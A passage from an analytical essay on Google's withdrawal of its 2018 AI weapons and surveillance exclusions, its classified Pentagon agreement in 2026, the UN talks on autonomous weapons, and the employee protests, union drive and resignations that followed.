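Human Rights Watch said the episode showed "why voluntary guidelines are not a substitute for regulation and enforceable law". Mahmoudi said a "facade of self-regulation" must not distract from the need for legislation. EPIC repeated its long-standing call for stronger regulation, and Stop Killer Robots said political leaders should respond by creating international rules. The need for binding rules was the critics' best-supported argument, because Google had deleted its own prohibitions in a day and no court or regulator had any say.

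The demand for legislation is in tension with the demand to restore the pledge. If a company can drop a promise whenever it becomes inconvenient, restoring it achieves little and might even do harm by persuading legislators that the company is already dealing with the problem. Amnesty made both demands in the same statement. No Tech for Apartheid came closer to contradicting itself, since it called the commitment toothless but also accused executives of betraying workers by removing it.

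A critic can consistently call for the pledge's return while thinking it too weak, by treating it as a stopgap. Laws take years, and contracts signed in the meantime may be hard to undo. Even a promise that Google could break would give employees and journalists a standard to hold it to, and Google would lose some trust by breaking it. The campaign's position makes sense for a similar reason, because a promise may restrain a company very little and workers can still learn from its removal what the company plans to do next. But a critic cannot consistently accept a restored pledge as a settlement. Amnesty did not, since it also called binding rules "essential".

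A pledge can also cover areas that legislators leave out. The NYU Stern centre pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which bans live facial recognition in publicly accessible places, with very narrow exceptions, and imposes strict duties on other kinds of surveillance. The Act is already more precise than Google's old clause for those uses in Europe, but it excludes military applications. Governments write the rules and also buy the weapons, so they have a reason to exempt themselves, and a supplier's refusal may then be one of the few limits left. General humanitarian law still applies to armies, as the centre noted, but it does not specifically ban AI weapons.

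### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

In 2019, Mary Wareham, the coordinator of Stop Killer Robots, wrote to the heads of Google and Alphabet recommending a public commitment never to help develop fully autonomous weapons. The campaign evidently did not think Google's 2018 exclusions had settled the matter. Its main aim, however, was a treaty, and its *Advocacy briefing* for 2026 urged governments to start negotiating one that November.

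Countries met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to begin drafting an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. The conference president, Julien Thoni, told AFP that the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which are lawful but open to regulation by states (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Countries have not decided whether the instrument will be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and many countries had wanted a commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

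Most governments favoured such rules, but the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about two o'clock on the final morning, under the draft, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold, who works for the advocacy group Lex International, blamed both the United States and Russia for weakening the text.

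Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called it "disappointing". Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organised the pledge that DeepMind signed in 2018, complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue". Thoni's account was more hopeful. The decision gave the talks a task and a date, but it also left every country with a veto over the outcome.

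Even a strong treaty would replace only part of what Google removed. It would cover weapons that attack without human control, but not surveillance, and probably not software that recommends targets for an officer to approve. Project Maven would have been legal under it. Løvold argues that states serious about preventing harm from AI weapons must now pursue rules outside the convention, where Russia could not block them. Governments did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997, but neither Russia nor the United States joined that treaty. If the United States also stayed out of a treaty on AI weapons, it would have no obligation under that treaty to restrict what Google sells to the Pentagon.

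## What has Google done since, and did protest change it?

Google has sold the Pentagon steadily more AI since it deleted the 2018 exclusions. It had already won a share of a $9 billion military cloud contract in December 2022, while the exclusions were still in force. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

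On 9 December 2025 Google announced that Gemini would power GenAI.mil, an AI service for all 3 million people who work for the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The elected board of the Alphabet Workers Union quoted the deleted weapons clause in its *AWU Statement on Google’s Partnership with the U.S. Department of War* (2025) and objected that workers could not know which military applications they were contributing to. However, the clause would probably have allowed most of this work, because GenAI.mil ran on unclassified systems and Google had said in 2018 that it would keep helping the armed forces with tasks such as training and recruitment.

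At a staff meeting in January 2026, DeepMind's leaders spoke of "leaning more" into national security, TechSpot reported. In March, Google provided Pentagon staff with AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks, again on unclassified systems, according to The Next Web.

Google then signed the classified agreement on Monday 27 April 2026, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A spokesperson said that it amended an existing contract. The Pentagon uses its classified networks for purposes including mission planning and weapons targeting, so Google's AI could now be part of work much closer to the fighting.

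### The terms of the classified agreement

Google has not published the agreement. The public knows its terms mainly from The Information, a technology news site, which reported that the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the parties agree that Google's AI is not meant for mass surveillance within the United States or for autonomous weapons, including the choice of targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control", and that the Pentagon "should not" put it to such uses. But Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

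A hypothetical case shows why critics call the limits unenforceable. If an army unit used Gemini to choose targets and an officer approved each one after a glance, Google would first have to find out, although the work was secret. It would then have to show that the officer's oversight was not "appropriate", a word that the reported terms leave undefined. Even if it succeeded, "should not" expresses an expectation and may not create a duty, and Google has no veto over lawful decisions. If Gemini's own filters blocked the unit's requests, the government could ask Google to change them.

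The wording also leaves unclear whether the phrase about human oversight applies only to autonomous weapons or also allows domestic mass surveillance as long as somebody oversees it. The word "lawful" excludes less than it seems to. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that US agencies can legally buy Americans' data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice can amount to mass surveillance.

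The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to make human control of weapons more definite by requiring that an operator have at least five seconds to consider a decision, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Five seconds is very little time to work out whether a man on a screen is a fighter, but officials could at least check whether a system allowed it, which they can't do with a standard like "appropriate".

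Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, compared the agreement with OpenAI's and found that OpenAI appeared to have obtained a contractual guarantee against some kinds of domestic mass surveillance, while Google had not. OpenAI also says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. Bullock cautioned that less of OpenAI's contract was public, so other clauses might weaken the guarantee.

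Google replied that it was giving the Pentagon access to its commercial models through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model, on "industry-standard" terms. A spokesperson said the company remained committed to the "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Kent Walker made the same point in a memo to staff on 28 April. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reported that he wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days" but did not confirm that the agreement existed. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that in October, after two more researchers resigned, Google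 defended itself by citing the oversight it says it applies to public-sector work.

None of this answers the critics. An API controls how a customer reaches the model, but it doesn't necessarily show Google what the customer is asking, especially on a secret network. Google can review a contract before deciding whether to take it, but it can do little about a use that nobody reports to it. Google's reference to industry standards is accurate, but it shows only that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms.

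Anthropic refused such terms, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic sued. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, although a court in California had found a parallel one unconstitutional the month before.

### The letter to Pichai

More than 600 employees had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse the agreement. Many worked at DeepMind or in the cloud business, and more than 20 were directors, senior directors or vice presidents, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The signatories wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes, and that the people who build them are responsible for preventing their worst uses. They demanded that Google reject all classified work because they saw no other way to guarantee that the company would not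 become associated with serious harm. Their concerns included lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026).

Their argument about monitoring was sound. A company can look for abuse among its ordinary customers and cut them off, but on a classified network it may have to take the customer's word. But their demand was broader than the argument required. It would have ruled out defending classified networks against hackers, which few of the critics oppose. Miller also noted that the letter suggested no other way for Google to work with the military.

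The letter also came late. Bloomberg reported on it around midday in Washington on 27 April, and Google signed the agreement within hours. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan, but many employees still did not know about the agreement because Google had never announced it to them.

### Turner's proposal

Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, had spent the previous two months trying to prevent the agreement. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language that would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, while allowing uses such as missile defence. Under the proposal, Google's chief scientist would have appointed a seven-member body to advise on contracts, with two seats reserved for the cloud business. The body could not have blocked a contract or delayed one by more than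 ten days, but if executives overrode its advice, Google would have had to disclose this to its AI staff in a yearly report.

This dealt with the main weakness of the 2018 exclusions, which was that Google could apply, ignore or delete them without explaining itself to anyone. The proposal still depended heavily on the chief scientist's judgement, and Turner accepted that the Pentagon would have refused the terms. But it would have given Google a definite point at which to walk away.

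Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, who referred it to senior policy staff. Junior colleagues reviewed it, but the senior staff never answered Turner. Turner also tried to persuade Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, to threaten to resign, because Turner thought Google would worry more about losing one person it could hardly replace than a hundred others. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Turner concluded from the agreement's weak terms that Dean had never made the threat. That is a guess, since Google might have signed the agreement even if Dean had threatened to resign. Dean left in August without publicly linking the departure to the agreement.

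### The union and the resignations

On 5 May DeepMind employees in Britain asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, as their representatives. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 98 per cent of the CWU members at DeepMind who voted supported the request. Recognition would cover around 1,000 staff, but they did not all have a vote, so we can infer little from the result about general opinion at the laboratory. The CWU members wanted Google to end the American and Israeli militaries' use of its AI, restore the 2018 pledge, create an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

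The right to refuse is the most modest of these demands, and Google could grant it without losing a customer. But it would be of limited use to people who work on Gemini. When they improve the model's reasoning, they improve it for every customer, including the Pentagon, so they could avoid military work only by leaving Gemini.

Google replied that there had been "no vote to unionize" and that it valued constructive dialogue with employees. The unions gave it ten working days to recognise them or agree to mediated talks before they began a formal legal process. It is unclear whether Google ever agreed.

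Several employees left instead. Turner, whose last day was 9 June, argued in an essay published in July that the agreement appeared to break DeepMind's 2018 promise not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and that Hassabis's "seat at the table" had produced no binding limits. According to Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, also resigned in June and wrote that Google's management had "lost its moral compass".

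Two DeepMind researchers then resigned in October, which Hindustan Times covered in *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns* (2026). Andreas Kirsch had been "incredibly ashamed" of the agreement in April and had argued in an essay that trust in a company's leaders is no substitute for governance.

Sofia Liguori worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently and had signed the April letter. Liguori stopped work the day after news of the agreement, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that Liguori objected to the military contracts with both the United States and Israel, and feared that the technology would make it easier to "escalate the brutality of war". Liguori had also come to object to more than the contracts,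 and in the resignation letter called the race to deploy general-purpose AI agents in present-day society "a terrible idea". Restoring the 2018 exclusions would have addressed Turner's complaint much better than Liguori's.

### Would the 2018 exclusions have stopped the agreement?

The exclusion on overall harm would probably not have stopped the agreement, because it let Google weigh the benefits against the risks. But Google could hardly do that without knowing what the Pentagon would use Gemini for. The exclusion also called for appropriate safety constraints, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to adjust the filters on request.

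The weapons clause is harder to apply. Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure people, and most of the Pentagon's staff probably use it for office work. But the clause also covered technologies whose "implementation" was to cause or directly facilitate injury. It doesn't apply when an officer asks Gemini to summarise maintenance records, but if a unit connects Gemini to intelligence reports and has it rank people to strike, that system directly facilitates injury, regardless of why Google built the model.

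Google could argue that "principal" also applies to "implementation", so a little targeting among millions of harmless requests would not count. It could also argue that the Pentagon, not Google, had deployed the targeting system. The first argument works only if one judges the contract as a whole. The 2018 principles suggested judging each system separately, since they asked whether Google was integrating tools for a customer, and the targeting system fails that test. The second argument would be much weaker if Google's engineers had set up the system or loosened its filters.

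The clause would matter less for weapons that run Gemini on board. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan in May that such models were still too large and slow to put in a drone. People could still use them at a desk to choose targets beforehand.

The 2018 surveillance clause had no "principal purpose" test. It covered using information as well as gathering it, so it could apply to Gemini even if somebody else had collected the data. If analysts bought the location records of everyone in a foreign city and asked Gemini to list the people who visit a certain mosque, the reported limits in the agreement would not apply, because they mention only domestic surveillance. The 2018 clause might apply, because international norms on privacy protect foreigners too, but it is weakened by governments' disagreement about what those norms allow in intelligence work.

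The fourth exclusion covered technologies whose purpose violated principles of international law and human rights. It would probably have allowed the agreement, which permits only lawful uses, but the government's own lawyers are the first to decide what is lawful.

The 2018 exclusions might not have prevented Google from selling Gemini to the Pentagon for classified work, but they would have prohibited some of the Pentagon's possible uses of it. Whether Google is now doing what it once promised not to do depends on which tasks the military gives Gemini, whose data it analyses, how closely people check the results, and whether Google's staff have adapted the model or its filters. The Pentagon keeps nearly all of this secret.

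To keep its old promise to stay out of targeting and abusive surveillance, Google would have needed some power to refuse such work, but it reportedly agreed that it had no veto over lawful operations. Still, the old rules might not have prevented the deal. Google signed the Project Nimbus contract while those rules were in force, and that contract also reportedly limited its power to refuse service.

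### Why 2018 and 2026 ended differently

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | More than 4,000 | More than 600 at first, later about 1,000 |
| Contract | Analysis of drone footage, worth $9 million to perhaps $15 million | General-purpose AI for classified work, added to an existing contract |
| Labour market | Engineers in demand and well treated | Layoffs, cost-cutting and growing use of AI to write software |
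| Management | Let the contract lapse and published the AI Principles | Signed the agreement and defended it |
| Government pressure | Mostly criticism from politicians and rival companies | The Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic for refusing |

The 2018 protest changed which military work Google would do without turning its management against military work in general. Google stopped its image-recognition work for Maven, but Walker told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept (2019) that another company would take over and run some of the project on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Later in 2019, Walker ruled out working directly on weapons but said that Google wanted more Pentagon contracts, according to Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* (2019).

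Employees have lost bargaining power since then. Laura Nolan, the former Google engineer, told Fortune that layoffs had made it harder to organise and that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. The much smaller number of signatures from a larger workforce fits this account, but it could also be that more employees now accept military work or that fewer heard about the agreement in time.

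Government pressure is another plausible cause. A Pentagon memo in January had given AI contractors 180 days to accept terms allowing any lawful use, and Anthropic's treatment showed what might happen to a company that refused. But pressure cannot explain everything, because OpenAI dealt with the same Pentagon and reportedly obtained better terms. Google had also deleted its exclusions and put Gemini on GenAI.mil before the Pentagon punished anyone for refusing.

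The best explanation is that Google's managers wanted this business and had much less reason than in 2018 to give it up. Ending Maven meant losing a small contract, though some had hoped it would lead to larger ones. By 2026 the US defence budget included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, according to The Next Web, and most of Google's rivals had already agreed to similar terms. The weaker labour market and the threat from Washington made it easier for managers to take work they already wanted.

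The loss of the 2018 exclusions probably mattered less. The Maven protesters won before Google had any AI Principles for them to cite. A contract with an end date and several months to organise helped them more, while the signatories of the 2026 letter had only a few hours.

Public pressure could still affect the terms of an AI company's Pentagon agreement in 2026. After OpenAI signed its agreement, employees protested and customers boycotted ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Google's agreement attracted much less attention outside the company, and its employees had no comparable boycott to support them.

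Protest may also have had a delayed but brief effect on the Pentagon, making Google a less attractive supplier. The New York Times reported in March that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven and because its researchers had signed the brief supporting Anthropic.

Tom's Hardware reported that Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon programme for drone swarms after an internal ethics review. This is good evidence that Google's review can still stop a project, but there is no clear evidence that employees' protests caused the withdrawal.

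The protesters could more plausibly claim a concession in November 2026. DeepMind researchers had challenged a clause in their contracts that banned them from ever disparaging Google, and Liguori had criticised the company publicly despite having signed it. A Google executive then told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reported that Google also changed its contracts for new employees, but that researchers were still asking it to amend the old ones. Until it does, former employees who speak about its military work have only the company's word that it will not sue them.
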